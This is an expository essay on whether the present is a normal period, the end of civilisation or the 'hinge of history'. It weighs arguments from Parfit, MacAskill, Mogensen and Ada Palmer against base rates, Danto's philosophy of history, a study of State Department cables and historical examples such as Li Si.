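# Is the Present a Normal Period of History, the End of Civilisation or a Unique Turning Point?

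## What it means to call a period normal, final or unique

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, because what they do could shape the very long-run future. Most of the debate over it has taken place among philosophers and within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reason. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *hinge of history* lists the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord among its supporters. Opponents hold that the present is a normal period, whose choices matter greatly but about as much as those of many other periods. A third view, older than both, is that civilisation is close to its end.

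In the Meant For You podcast episode *Ada Palmer on Surviving the End of the World… Again and Again* (2025), Ada Palmer, a novelist who also teaches early modern European history at the University of Chicago, argues that the present is a normal period. She calls it "a normally apocalyptic moment" rather than a "uniquely apocalyptic" one, meaning that people 50 or 100 years ago were as frightened as people are now and had as much to lose. She supports this with parallels going back to ancient Rome. She still thinks much is at stake, and says that people can reduce "100% harm to 70% harm" and have a duty to do so.

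Parfit took the opposite view for three decades. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) wrote that the ethics of future generations is the most important part of moral theory because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". "We live during the hinge of history," Parfit (2011) wrote in *On what matters*, adding that the world had never changed so fast and that humanity, if it acted wisely, would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk to the Oxford Union, he said that this may be "the most critical part of the history of the universe", since humans may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe and so the only possible founders of a galactic civilisation (Oxford Union, 2015). This claim about the universe depends on our being alone. In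 print, Parfit asserted the hinge claim in passing and never argued for it.

Parfit and Palmer differ more in tone than in substance. Parfit's hinge lasts several centuries, so 1925 and 2025 could both fall within it or at its edge, and Palmer's comparison with people 100 years ago does not contradict him. But her remark that every generation has to save the world contradicts him, or comes close to it, because it includes generations that had neither modern science nor modern weapons.

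### Four claims that people run together

Writers on this subject easily shift between different claims. HNN's *Are We Living at the "Hinge of History"?* (2020), a press article from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, moves within a few lines from "unprecedented" to "the most influential period of time ever" to "a turning point". A year can be unprecedented without having much effect on the next thousand years, and a turning point need not be the most influential period, since history may contain many turning points.

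The weakest claim is that the present is consequential, meaning that what people do now will matter a great deal to those who come later. A stronger claim is that the present is the most consequential period so far. The hinge of history hypothesis, that the present is the most consequential period in the whole past and future, is stronger again. The claim that civilisation is about to end is instead a forecast, which could be true even if nobody's choices made any difference to the outcome.

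A period can be more influential than all earlier ones and still have more influential ones ahead of it. MacAskill, the best-known critic of the hinge hypothesis, thinks ours is such a period. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he concluded that the hypothesis is quite unlikely to be true. One of his two main arguments is that people's influence has grown through history along with their knowledge and opportunities, and will probably go on growing. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply from the same Oxford institute, pointed out that MacAskill must therefore hold that the present is more influential than every era before it. MacAskill and Palmer both reject the idea that our time is unique, but MacAskill does not think it is normal in Palmer's sense.

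Whether the hinge hypothesis can be true if civilisation is about to end depends on how it is worded. MacAskill's version says that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live, so it can be true only if humanity survives. He suggests "among the million most influential" as a more precise reading. Mogensen objects that for Parfit the hinge is the time when survival is in doubt, whereas anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would also know that extinction was not coming soon, and would have no reason to hurry to prevent it. Mogensen proposes requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, meaning the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. Someone who sees a real chance of extinction this century can accept this version.

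MacAskill (2019) explains his wording in an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He argues that the usual arguments for the hinge imply that if people act wisely this century, a vast future will probably follow and this century will have been the decisive one. Anyone who accepts those arguments should therefore give a fair probability to both being true, so MacAskill can test the combined claim. He also thinks Parfit would accept that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever. Unless Parfit thought self-destruction extremely likely, MacAskill reasons, he must have given the combined claim a probability above 10%. Mogensen nevertheless has the better reading of Parfit, and the difference in wording affects the strength of the probability argument against the hinge.

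"About to end" is ambiguous too, since it could refer to either civilisational collapse or an existential catastrophe. Civilisational collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of population, political order and economic complexity, and societies have recovered from such losses. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Evidence that collapses are common is therefore not evidence that extinction is near.

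### Change, danger, pivotal events and the power to steer

In his 2011 passage, Parfit says that the world is changing faster than ever, that the danger is greater than ever, that the present period is decisive, and that the outcome depends on whether people act wisely. Any one of these can be true of a period without the others.

Wealth and technology could grow quickly for a century and still leave the long-run future as open as before. A period can also be dangerous without people being able to do anything about it. MacAskill says that if the risk of extinction were high and nobody could lower it, that fact would interest historians but would not help anyone decide how to act. His example is a European in 1600, who faced the same asteroids and supervolcanoes as people do today, but did not know about them and could not have done anything about them anyway.

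To separate pivotal events from the power to steer them, MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but cannot know it. That person lives at a *pivotal* time but is not *influential*. In the 2019 post, MacAskill allowed that real hunter-gatherers could have done more to speed up technology than anyone can now, but he doubted that they could have known that innovation would help people in the distant future. He noted that before the seventeenth century people did not even have the concept of expected value, the sum of the possible results of an act, each weighted by its probability. People today could also have great opportunities but understand too little to use them.

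MacAskill calls what the hunter-gatherer lacks "influentialness", meaning how much expected good one can do by directly spending a unit of resources at a given time. In the 2019 post, one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second, on condition that the recipient spends it on direct work and does not invest it. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main, or the main, consideration in what we should do.

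Several consequences follow, and some of them are odd.

- Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if they never said a word to him. The definition covers what a person could do and takes no account of what they did.
- Influence per person can differ from influence per period. The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth as a whole, yet with only a fifth as many people alive in the seventeenth century, one altruist then might have had more effect.
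- Place and circumstances matter as well as date. A farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to the opportunities that might make this century special, so MacAskill extends the idea from times to particular people at particular times.
- Investment does not count, and by "investment" MacAskill means both saving money and using one's time to recruit more altruists.

In the economist Philip Trammell's model of when to give money away, the good that a philanthropist does in a given year depends on how much she spends, how quickly the returns to further spending fall, and the year's influentialness, which is a scale factor for the quality of the opportunities open to her. This is different from how much happened in a period, so a century that a historian would rank as eventful can score low on MacAskill's scale.

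Mogensen finds the definition unclear in two places. The first is whose beliefs determine the expected good. MacAskill says that the probabilities are our own, yet he counts past people's ignorance against their influence. By our lights, an ignorant person may have been able to do enormous good without knowing it. Mogensen suggests asking what past people would have chosen, by their own beliefs, had they tried to do the most good, and then valuing that choice by ours. This fits the hunter-gatherer, who would have chosen badly through no fault of his own. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is where to draw the line between investment and direct expenditure. MacAskill treats recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to treat a lasting change in a society's values, for example through religious institutions, as direct expenditure. Mogensen sees no principle behind the line, and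 moving it could change which centuries count as influential, since early people may have had their largest effects through the values they passed on.

Some supporters of the hinge have in mind a unique transition, a change that happens once and fixes much of what follows. In *The Most Important Century* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that whatever becomes the main force in world events this century, perhaps advanced artificial intelligence, could go on to create very stable civilisations across the galaxy for billions of years. His companion note, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* (2021), adds the idea of lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions can be kept in force indefinitely. On this view, the century could be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, not only for humans. Such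 a transition would make the time when it happens pivotal, but whether it would also make the people alive then influential is a separate question, as it was for the hunter-gatherer.

### Priors, evidence and the choice of comparison

Much of the dispute is about how strong the evidence must be before people should believe they live at a special time. As an analogy, suppose a smoke alarm goes off in an office, and an employee asks how often offices like hers have a real fire. The answer is a *base rate*, and the offices she counts as similar are her *reference class*. If such an office has a fire on one working day in 1,000, then 1 in 1,000 is a sensible *prior*, the probability she gives to a fire before taking the alarm into account.

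Suppose next that the alarm always sounds when there is a fire, and that burnt toast also sets it off on one fireless day in 50. The noise is then 50 times as probable if there is a fire as if there is none. That ratio is the *Bayes factor*, and she multiplies her prior odds by it:

odds of fire after the alarm = odds of fire before the alarm × P(alarm if fire) ÷ P(alarm if no fire)

Odds of 1 to 999 become 50 to 999, which is a probability of just under 5%. This is her *posterior*. She should still leave the building, because leaving costs little and fires kill, but she should expect to find toast. For a sense of scale, MacAskill reports that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". (A footnote in his chapter defines the Bayes factor as the odds after the evidence;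 his calculations follow the usual definition, the one above.)

The reference class can matter as much as the evidence. If her office sits above a restaurant, and offices above restaurants have a fire on one day in 100, the same alarm puts the probability of a fire at about one in three. Fire records may show which class is the better guide for an office, but people cannot agree on what they are comparing when the subject is a century of world history. *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future* (katydee, 2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasted two pictures of the next hundred years. Wars and the collapse of nations counted as business as usual, since both have gone on for thousands of years, while human extinction or a runaway growth in machine intelligence would make a "new" future. The record seemed to katydee to favour business as usual, but katydee had doubts about whether the method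 suited so large a question.

One commenter answered that world population and output per person are each about 20 times what they were under the Roman Empire, so total wealth has grown some 400-fold. If recent growth simply continued, wealth would multiply more than 30 times by 2100. On those measures, a century in which little changed would be unusual. katydee replied that life had stayed much the same since Rome in the respects that count, and that including things like computing power in "the human experience" seemed arbitrary. Neither persuaded the other. They agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about which facts make one period resemble another. "Normal" can mean that conditions stay as they were or that change continues at its usual pace, and after two centuries of growth, change at the usual pace could produce a world that nobody alive today would recognise.

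### Which argument bears on which claim

The main arguments in the debate address different claims, so a good argument against one of them may leave the others standing.

| Argument | Claim it bears on most directly |
|---|---|
| Historians will see our period as one among many | The present is the most consequential period so far |
| Earlier generations wrongly announced a decisive age or the end | How far to trust our own impression that a strong claim is true |
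| Societies suffer disruption and collapse at some measurable rate | Civilisation is about to end, in the sense of collapse |
| It is improbable that we, of all people, live at the most important time | The hinge of history hypothesis |
| Growth is unusually fast, and civilisation is still young and small | The most consequential period so far; the hinge, if later periods cannot match these conditions |
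| Humanity now has the means to destroy itself | Civilisation is about to end, in the sense of extinction; the hinge, if the danger is temporary and people can reduce it |
| Artificial intelligence may bring about a unique transition | The hinge, if people now can affect how the transition goes |

The argument from danger has two entries because Carl Sagan and later Ord joined it to the hope that humanity is passing through a time of perils, a limited period of high existential risk followed by lasting safety. If lasting safety did not follow, high risk would suggest a short future and would not support the hinge view.

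Only part of the table matters to someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it for later altruists. Donors can't send resources back to 1600, so comparing the present with the past helps them only as a clue to how the present compares with the future. MacAskill adds that whether the most influential time is one century away or ten makes little difference to the decision, since either would be a reason to save. He therefore tests a bolder claim than Parfit's, which was about the next few centuries and could be true even if the best time to act came long after everyone now alive had died.

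## The claim that historians will find our period normal

Palmer thinks the present is dangerous in a normal way because she sees the last six centuries as one long upheaval. "For twenty generations we have been living in an information revolution," Palmer (2023) wrote in *We are an information revolution species*, where she treats artificial intelligence as the latest of many information technologies. It follows advances in paper, woodblocks, movable type, pamphlets, the telegraph, radio and television, which all arrived gradually. Gutenberg's bulky Bibles appeared around 1450, pocket-sized books forty years later, and networks of pamphleteers and news riders twenty years after that. In 1517, London printers had Luther's Ninety-Five Theses in print seventeen days after he released them in Wittenberg, when people in both cities could still remember scribes taking six months to make one book.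 Palmer concludes that information revolutions are "the normal state of human life".

"We're in pretty precedented times," Palmer told the newsletter writer Sam Matey in *Interview with Professor Ada Palmer* (2026). She regards computers, the internet, mobile phones and social media as stages of one technological revolution, although people often feel that they have lived through ten in thirty years. Books, pamphlets, newspapers and magazines were likewise stages of the print revolution. She expects the current revolution to take about a century and a half in all.

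She finds precedents for the danger too. On a 2024 podcast quoted in Fix The News' *The Long History of AI*, she said "The world doesn't stay saved" and called this the story of the last 150 years. That is a small part of the past, and short enough to fall within the period Parfit called the hinge of history.

Palmer thinks people in such times can hope for partial victory. A peace movement that fails to prevent a war still achieves something if it makes the war smaller and less destructive. In *On Progress and Historical Change* (2016), an essay on her blog Ex Urbe, she looks for measures of progress that a stranded time traveller could explain in any century. She suggests infant mortality, malnutrition, the frequency of massacres, and the share of people who can be murdered without real consequences for the killer. She puts present-day America "far below the geohistorical norm" on the last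 measure.

Palmer thinks the present is normal in the kind of change people are living through and the kind of choice it gives them, but not in every respect. She expects conditions to keep changing. When she builds a future world for a novel, she asks what is unstable now and was different 200 years ago, and assumes it will be different again in another 200. Her list includes marriage, the family, suburbs, transport, the food supply, and the idea that each people should have its own country, which she takes to be about 180 years old.

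### From the past to a forecast about historians

All of this compares the present with the past. In the interview with Matey, Palmer did not go on to forecast what later historians will think. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2026), in *Ada Palmer on Inventing the Renaissance*, asks how future historians will label this era, but the question is his own and he leaves it open. Palmer came closest to an answer when she told Matey that we don't know which odd moment future historians will pick out, and joked that they may decide the invention of reality television caused the twenty-first century.

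The forecast is therefore best read as an implication of her case. Historians writing in 2500, for example, would see a series of information revolutions that began long before our time and continued long after it. They would find people at every stage who thought the stakes were enormous, and were often right. They would have no reason to single out the decades around 2026, except perhaps as the early middle of the digital stage.

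That argument needs a premise about the future as well as the past. Palmer supplies one with her saying "Nothing is more similar to the future than the past", but this is a rule of thumb, and she does not always trust it. She wrote in 2016 that she does not "presume to predict", because history teaches complexity rather than predictability.

A second difficulty is her own claim that each of the twenty generations "has been more powerful than the last". Taken literally, this puts her close to MacAskill's view that influence keeps growing. If both are right, a historian in 2500 who ranked periods by how much people could do would place ours above every earlier one and below the later ones, so our period would be normal only in that it fit the trend.

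### What a perfect chronicler could not write

Even if the future resembles the past, people alive now may be unable to tell how historians will judge them. The philosopher Arthur Danto gave the classic argument for this in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything as it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it all down. Danto argued that this chronicle would still lack much of what historians write, because the chronicler does not know the future.

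His best-known example is the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." In May of that year, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and a secretary out of a castle window, and the revolt that followed grew into the war. The chronicler could record everything that happened in the room, including everyone's motives, but could not write that sentence, because it depends on the war lasting until 1648. Similarly, the chronicler could record Isaac Newton's birth in 1642 but could not describe it as the birth of a great scientist. Danto used the term *narrative sentences* for statements that describe one event by referring to later ones.

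*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophical paper, distinguishes two reasons why people who have all the facts of their day can still miss an event's importance. One is that the future may still be open. In 1618 nothing had yet settled how long the Thirty Years' War would last. Biologists face the same problem when a population splits in two, since the split counts as the origin of a species only if the two groups eventually become different enough. The other reason is that people may lack the concept they need. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours examining rocks in a Welsh valley and missed the obvious marks left by a glacier, because neither was thinking in terms of glaciers.

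Palmer's favourite case has elements of both. Early in the fifteenth century, the book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a copy of Lucretius's poem on atoms. Palmer told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* (2026), that two dozen people in the world could read it then, and that a century later some 30,000 could, thanks to print, translations and footnotes. These readers included medical students. As Patel retells her account, some of them wondered whether atoms might explain disease, and this eventually led to germ theory and vaccines. Historians may dispute how much credit Lucretius deserves, but a chronicler who witnessed the find could have recorded only that a scholar had found another old manuscript.

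Claims about the importance of our own period are narrative sentences. "The early twenty-first century was the most influential time in history" and "the early twenty-first century was a normal period" both refer to every later century, so Danto's chronicler could not write either of them today.

The practical importance of this point is open to dispute. *What did Danto show?* accepts the argument about the chronicler but considers it negligible in practice, because everyone already knows that some things are unsettled and that new concepts may one day overturn current explanations, and neither fact is a reason to stop investigating. *Danto's Dialectic*, another philosophical study, reads Danto as a defender of historical knowledge who holds that the conditions sceptics regard as barriers to knowing the past are what make that knowledge possible. On that reading, historians are right to use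 hindsight, and a verdict on us from 2500 could be sound even though nobody now can anticipate it.

Danto's argument also concerns what people can know, which leaves room for reasonable expectations about the future. The philosopher Louis Mink observed that we may predict that a famine will cause migration without being able to say how many people will leave, when, or where they will go. Similarly, an observer in 1618 could have judged it likely that a religious revolt inside the Holy Roman Empire would spread, though no one could yet have called it the start of the Thirty Years War. MacAskill's influentialness rests on expected good, which is a matter of reasonable expectation in this sense, so Danto's argument applies more strongly to claims about what historians will say than to claims about how much people can now expect to achieve.

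### Two million diplomatic cables

Politicians and journalists often call events historic, and sometimes they are right. People recognised the moon landing, the fall of the Berlin Wall and the discovery of the structure of DNA as historic at once, and have not changed their minds. In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues tested how reliable such judgements are by comparing how people judged a large set of documents at the time with how people judged the same documents decades later.

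The documents were 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its embassies and consulates from 1973 to 1979. Most dealt with routine matters such as officials' travel and embassy receptions. The researchers treated each cable as a stand-in for an event.

They measured a cable's importance at the time by the labels diplomats had attached to it, which showed how secret and urgent it was and whether it needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Two historians who knew the period chose 22 of these labels and gave each a weight, negative for signs of routine business, and a cable's score was the sum of its weights. They measured importance in hindsight by whether a cable appeared in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's official documentary history, whose editors work decades after the events and are legally required to provide a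 thorough, accurate and reliable record. The editors had included 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%.

The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a single number from 0 to 1. *Precision* is the share of flagged cables that the editors later included. *Recall* is the share of included cables that the method had flagged.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

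The diplomats' labels scored 0.86 when the sample held one ordinary cable for every historic one. The score fell to 0.33 with 50 ordinary cables for every historic one, to 0.24 with 100, and to 0.05 in the full archive, where the ratio was 1,132 to 1. The labels were informative, but historic cables were too rare in the full archive for the labels to pick them out reliably. The cables with the highest scores there were only four percentage points more likely to reach the official history than those with the lowest.

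Danto's argument applies to any observer, however clever, so the researchers also built a rough version of his chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model on the cables of 1973 to 1978, using the editors' choices, the labels and the topics of the messages. They then used it to search for the 168 historic cables among the 321,654 from 1979.

| Cables of 1979 | Diplomats' labels | Trained model |
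|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and in the official history | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but not in the official history | 753 | 173 |
| Not flagged, but in the official history | 151 | 141 |
| Not flagged, and not in the official history | 320,733 | 321,313 |

The diplomats' labels mostly produced false alarms. The model avoided many of these because it gave weight to a cable's subject, and so passed over messages that were merely very secret. But it still missed five of every six historic cables. The two methods had only 3 correct picks in common.

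The counts also allow the calculation used for the smoke alarm. The diplomats' labels were about 43 times as likely to flag a historic cable as an ordinary one, a Bayes factor that counts as strong evidence by most standards. Yet historic cables were so rare that only about one flagged cable in 45 turned out to be historic, so even a good judge of importance can be wrong almost every time they call something historic.

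One of the model's worst errors fits the idea that people may lack the concept they need to see that something is historic. The model gave the second-lowest score of any historic cable to one from a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable's author had marked it as administrative and left it unclassified. Historians now see it as a moment in the history of gay rights, a subject that barely existed in the records the model had learned from.

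Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", though they reject the extreme view that nobody can predict anything about history. Their figures somewhat understate the model's ability, because the editors print only some of the cables on any one subject, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as its correct picks. Counting those 83 as hits would raise its F1 score from 0.14 to 0.24. The measure of contemporary opinion also has a weakness, since historians chose its weights with hindsight.

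A century is also much larger than a cable, and the study gives some reason to think that people judge large matters better. Of the ten cables that scored highest on the diplomats' labels, eight concerned the biggest events of those years, such as the Iranian Revolution, the second arms-limitation treaty with the Soviet Union and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. Diplomats in 1979 knew which stories were big, but they could not pick out, among hundreds of thousands of messages, the few that would matter later. Comparing our century with a handful of earlier ones is more like judging the small, balanced sample, while picking out the most influential time in a future that may last for millions of years is like searching the full archive, or harder.

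### How historians divide up the past

A historian who calls a period normal must first decide where it begins and ends. The most familiar scheme in European history flattered its inventor's own time. In the 1420s and 1430s, Leonardo Bruni of Florence divided the past into a good antiquity, a bad dark age and the good age of revival in which he lived. Before him, the poet Petrarch, who had survived the Black Death, had called for Italy to escape what he saw as a fallen age by reviving the arts of Rome. Danaylov, summarising Palmer, describes such labels as rhetorical tools that people used to legitimise their own times by reshaping the past.

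Long stretches of history also seem shorter the further back they are. Palmer told Patel that as much time separates Petrarch's first appeal from Machiavelli's writings as separates Napoleon's childhood from the first human space flight. Most readers today place Petrarch and Machiavelli in one period, the Renaissance, but would not group Napoleon with Yuri Gagarin. Historians in 2500 may likewise fold our time into a longer period, and much that now seems like a sharp break could no longer stand out.

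Historians also disagree about when recent events began and ended. Some treat the two world wars as separate, while others treat them as parts of a single thirty-year conflict or an even longer crisis. During France's sixteenth-century wars of religion, peace sometimes lasted about a decade, long enough for someone to grow up in it, but historians call these periods pauses in a longer war. Palmer points out that to people living through them, the pauses must have felt exactly like the real peace that came at the end.

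*Whig history* presents the past as inevitable progress towards liberal democracy. In Ex Urbe, Palmer objects that Whig historians give too much space to whatever resembles the present and dismiss the rest as dead ends. Defenders of the hinge hypothesis could make a similar error if they treat all earlier history as preparation for the present. But a historian who expects continuity can make the opposite error and play down a real break because each step towards it had some precedent.

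Palmer herself often finds the precedents. Alexander VI, the Borgia pope, shocked people with his use of papal power, but she stresses that the earlier popes Paul II, Sixtus IV and Innocent VIII had each stretched it a little further. Seen this way, his reign was the next step in a long process.

Many political scientists and historical sociologists instead see history as long stretches of stability that alternate with *critical junctures*. These are fairly short periods when several outcomes are possible, and the choice among them sets later events on a path that becomes hard to leave. Once a country has written a constitution, for example, parties, courts and careers come to depend on it, so it becomes harder to replace each year. The storming of the Bastille in July 1789 may be an example of a critical juncture. As the historian William Sewell has argued, it changed what people understood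 by sovereignty, the right to rule, and that change shaped later revolutions.

Palmer's own teaching is consistent with both views. Each year her students simulate a papal election in the 1490s, playing cardinals, monarchs and minor functionaries, each with their own aims and resources. By the end of 2016 she had run the exercise four times. The same few powerful cardinals were the leading candidates every time, and one of the early favourites usually won. War always followed, though a different one each time. France might invade Spain, or join Spain against the Holy Roman Empire, and small acts such as a bribe, an insult or a whisper from a clerk decided which cities burned. Palmer concludes that large forces made war inevitable while individuals shaped the form it took.

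The exercise illustrates her view but can't test it, because she designed the rules and the game ends before anyone learns whether the differences last. Some plausibly would, since the popes in the game decide who gets the New World and whether the Inquisition will be more or less tolerant of new philosophies. Those decisions are critical junctures by any reasonable definition, and they result from a fairly ordinary papal election.

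The hinge of history claim requires one critical juncture, or one cluster of them, to matter far more than the rest, so a person can believe in critical junctures without accepting it.

### Survival, prehistory and foresight

The claim that historians will find our period normal assumes that there will be future historians, so using it to reassure people who fear the end of civilisation is circular. We can also look back on past dangers only because we survived them, so we would see a record of survival whether survival had been likely or lucky.

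The best reply is to make the forecast conditional: if historians exist in 2500, they will find our period normal. This claim is coherent and has some content, because most disasters leave historians behind. Petrarch lost many of his friends to the Black Death and went on writing. The conditional claim also applies directly to MacAskill's version of the hinge hypothesis, since both assume survival. But it does not address how likely survival is. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-six chance of extinction this century can accept the conditional forecast without changing that estimate.

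Another problem is that the twenty generations in which Palmer finds constant information revolutions cover about 570 years, or about 0.2% of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. For most of the rest, children could expect to live much as their grandparents had, so calling constant change the normal state of human life stretches the word a good deal. Palmer's own history of ideas supports this objection. She argues in Ex Urbe that before Francis Bacon, in the early seventeenth century, European thinkers did not expect later generations to live in a fundamentally different way: empires might rise and fall, but "plows will be plows". She adds that in the centuries since, each generation's experience has differed more and more from that of the one before.

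A defender can answer that years are the wrong unit. Population was tiny for most of those 300,000 years, so recent centuries contain a much larger share of all human lives than of all human time. Historians also work mainly from written records, which go back about 5,000 years, and 570 years is more than a tenth of that. The deep past had upheavals too. Matey and Palmer discuss the end of the last ice age and the flooding of Doggerland, the inhabited plain that once joined Britain to the continent.

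These answers give Palmer good grounds for denying that our generation stands out among the last twenty, but much weaker grounds for denying that the twenty together stand out from everything before them. A historian in 2500 could agree with both Palmer and Parfit by writing that the early twenty-first century was an ordinary part of an extraordinary age. Whether the age was extraordinary would depend on how long it lasted, since upheavals that continued until the year 10,000 would have become normal by then.

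Finally, if people are bad at seeing what will matter, they should distrust a confident claim of normality as much as a confident claim of uniqueness. The diplomats of the 1970s overlooked 151 historic cables from a single year. Patel retells a similar story from Palmer, in which censors in eighteenth-century France raided an underground bookshop. They were horrified by some treatises on the Trinity by Jansenists, members of a strict Catholic movement, but paid little attention to Voltaire and Rousseau, whom they wrongly thought ordinary.

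The strongest answer appeals to base rates. If nobody can tell which things will prove important, it is sensible to go by how often such things are important, and most are not. Someone who called every cable of 1979 unimportant would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. On this view, a person without special evidence should expect to live in an unremarkable time.

That answer is reasonable, but it has two limits. First, someone who calls every cable unimportant is nearly always right but finds none of the 168 important ones, so the policy is useless to anyone for whom missing one would do serious harm. Second, the answer depends on a reference class. The State Department's archive was already divided into cables, and its editors had already decided which ones mattered. Nobody has divided the past and future into comparable periods, and the base rate of "most important period" depends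 on how many there are.

Poor foresight also affects comparisons with the future much more than comparisons with the past. Historians already have most of what they need to judge whether print upset Luther's Europe as badly as social media has upset ours, and Palmer's evidence on such questions is strong. But comparing our period with later ones requires a theory of what the future will be like, and the record of the last twenty generations does not provide one.

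## What past announcements of a decisive age show

Some time after 247 BC, a former clerk named Li Si told the young king of Qin, a state in western China, that he could conquer his rivals and unite the world. According to the historian Sima Qian's biography, Li Si called this "a single opportunity in ten-thousand generations" (translation in ArcGIS StoryMaps' *Li Ssu*), or "the one moment in ten thousand ages" in another translation. He was largely right, although people usually collect such announcements as examples of error.

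He gave the king reasons specific to the time. Some four centuries earlier, Duke Mu of Qin had been powerful too but never annexed the eastern states, because the lords were still numerous and still respected the royal house of Zhou. Since then Zhou had declined, the lords had swallowed one another until six states remained in the east, and Qin had been winning for six generations. If the king delayed, the six could recover and unite against him.

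Qin's wars of conquest began in earnest in 230 BC and took nine years. Eno (2010), in *The Qin Dynasty*, calls that decade perhaps the greatest cataclysm in Chinese history. He thinks that even people who said the end was near must have expected it to take a generation or two. The conquest began an imperial tradition that lasted two thousand years, as Brashier (2008) notes in *Selectivity in Imaging the First Emperor*.

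The new emperor's forecast was much less accurate. Puett writes in *The Creation of Empire* that the emperor called himself the first of his line and expected his successors to be the second, the third and so on for ten thousand generations. The dynasty fell after about fourteen years. Li Si died before it fell, when the second emperor had him cut in half in a marketplace in 208 BC.

Li Si's success needs two qualifications. Ten thousand generations would be about 250,000 years, so his literal claim goes far beyond what anyone can confirm. Scholars also still dispute how sharp the break was. Pines's *Messianic Emperor* quotes a second-century AD writer who saw Qin as the heir to the last years of Zhou and the forerunner of the Han dynasty.

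The prediction in Li Si's speech, one of the best on record, may also owe something to hindsight. Sima Qian, the source for the speech, wrote about a century after the conquest, at the court of the dynasty that had replaced Qin, and Brashier shows that he thought little of Li Si and his master. Sima Qian may have composed the speech himself, as Puett suspects he did with another speech in the same history.

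### A general's letter to Machiavelli

On 25 February 1506, Ercole Bentivoglio, the commander of Florence's armies, wrote to urge Niccolò Machiavelli to continue his verse history of the previous decade. A French army had invaded Italy in 1494, and foreign powers had been fighting over the country ever since. Bentivoglio wrote that without the book, later generations "would not believe what prosperity Italy had before".

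Palmer's *Black Death, COVID, and Why We Keep Telling the Myth* sets this letter beside works Italians made in the same decade, including the *Mona Lisa*, Michelangelo's *David*, Raphael's *Marriage of the Virgin* and Bramante's design for the new St Peter's. She said in The Browser's *Ada Palmer on censorship, science fiction, and Machiavelli's laundry* that those years "felt like apocalypse" to the people living through them.

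They had good reason to feel that way. Palmer puts average life expectancy in Italy at 35 to 40 in the thirteenth century and at 18 in the city-states by 1500. Childhood deaths explain much of the fall, but the average age at death also dropped among people who reached 12, from 54 to between 45 and 48. In the two centuries after 1348, Florence had a major plague outbreak in 14% of years. Palmer distinguishes two meanings of "golden age": a time whose works later people admire, and a time that is good to live in. The Renaissance was golden only in the first sense, and Bentivoglio was writing about the second.

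Bentivoglio's letter is therefore a poor example of a false alarm, because Italy's political troubles did get worse. Imperial troops sacked Rome in 1527, and Florence lost its republic for good three years later. The letter says that future generations would not believe how good things had been, although Palmer recalled it in the interview as saying they would never believe how bad things were. Bentivoglio's memory may have misled him about the "happy state" from which he thought Italy had fallen. By Palmer's count, most Italian cities had gone through at least four violent changes of regime in the fifteenth century, and Petrarch had described an Italy covered with mortal wounds some 150 years before the letter, probably before the Black Death arrived.

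### Chronocentrism and the wish for an ending

In *On Chronocentrism* (Futures, 1974), the sociologist Jib Fowles named the habit of overrating one's own period "chronocentrism" and defined it as "the belief that one's own times are paramount". The journalist Tom Standage, in *The Victorian Internet* (1998), described it as the egotism of a generation that thinks it stands on "the very cusp of history". He was criticising people in the 1990s who thought the internet had no precedent. He argued that the Victorians had a better claim to have lived through a bewildering revolution in communications, because the telegraph cut the time needed to send a message across an ocean from weeks to minutes.

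People in the Victorian era also exaggerated the effects of new technology. When the first transatlantic cable began to carry messages in August 1858, two American writers, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick, declared that it would make old hostilities between nations impossible. The cable failed within weeks, and the American Civil War began less than three years later. Engineers laid a lasting cable in 1866. It transformed trade, news and diplomacy, so Briggs and Maverick were right to expect a great change, but it did not bring the peace they had predicted.

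The literary critic Frank Kermode proposed an explanation for chronocentrism in *The Sense of an Ending* (1967). People are born in the middle of a history that began long before them and will continue after they die. They understand stories by how they end, so they imagine an end to history too, and they place themselves close to it because this gives their own lives a position in the plot. Kermode compared this to the way we hear a clock's ticking as "tick-tock". The two sounds are the same, but we hear one as a beginning and the other as an end.

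He also observed that a prophecy of the end can be "disconfirmed without being discredited". William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by March 1844. When March passed, his followers settled on 22 October. When that day passed too, some decided that the date had been correct but the event had taken place in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of their group.

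Kermode drew his evidence from literature and theology, and his account would be hard to test. If it is true, people in every century will be drawn to the idea that the end is near, whether or not it is.

Self-interest is a simpler cause. Li Si wanted a position at court, so he had a motive to exaggerate. An adviser who says that the moment will never return gives a king a reason to appoint him at once, and the king did appoint Li Si. His reasons for the claim were still good.

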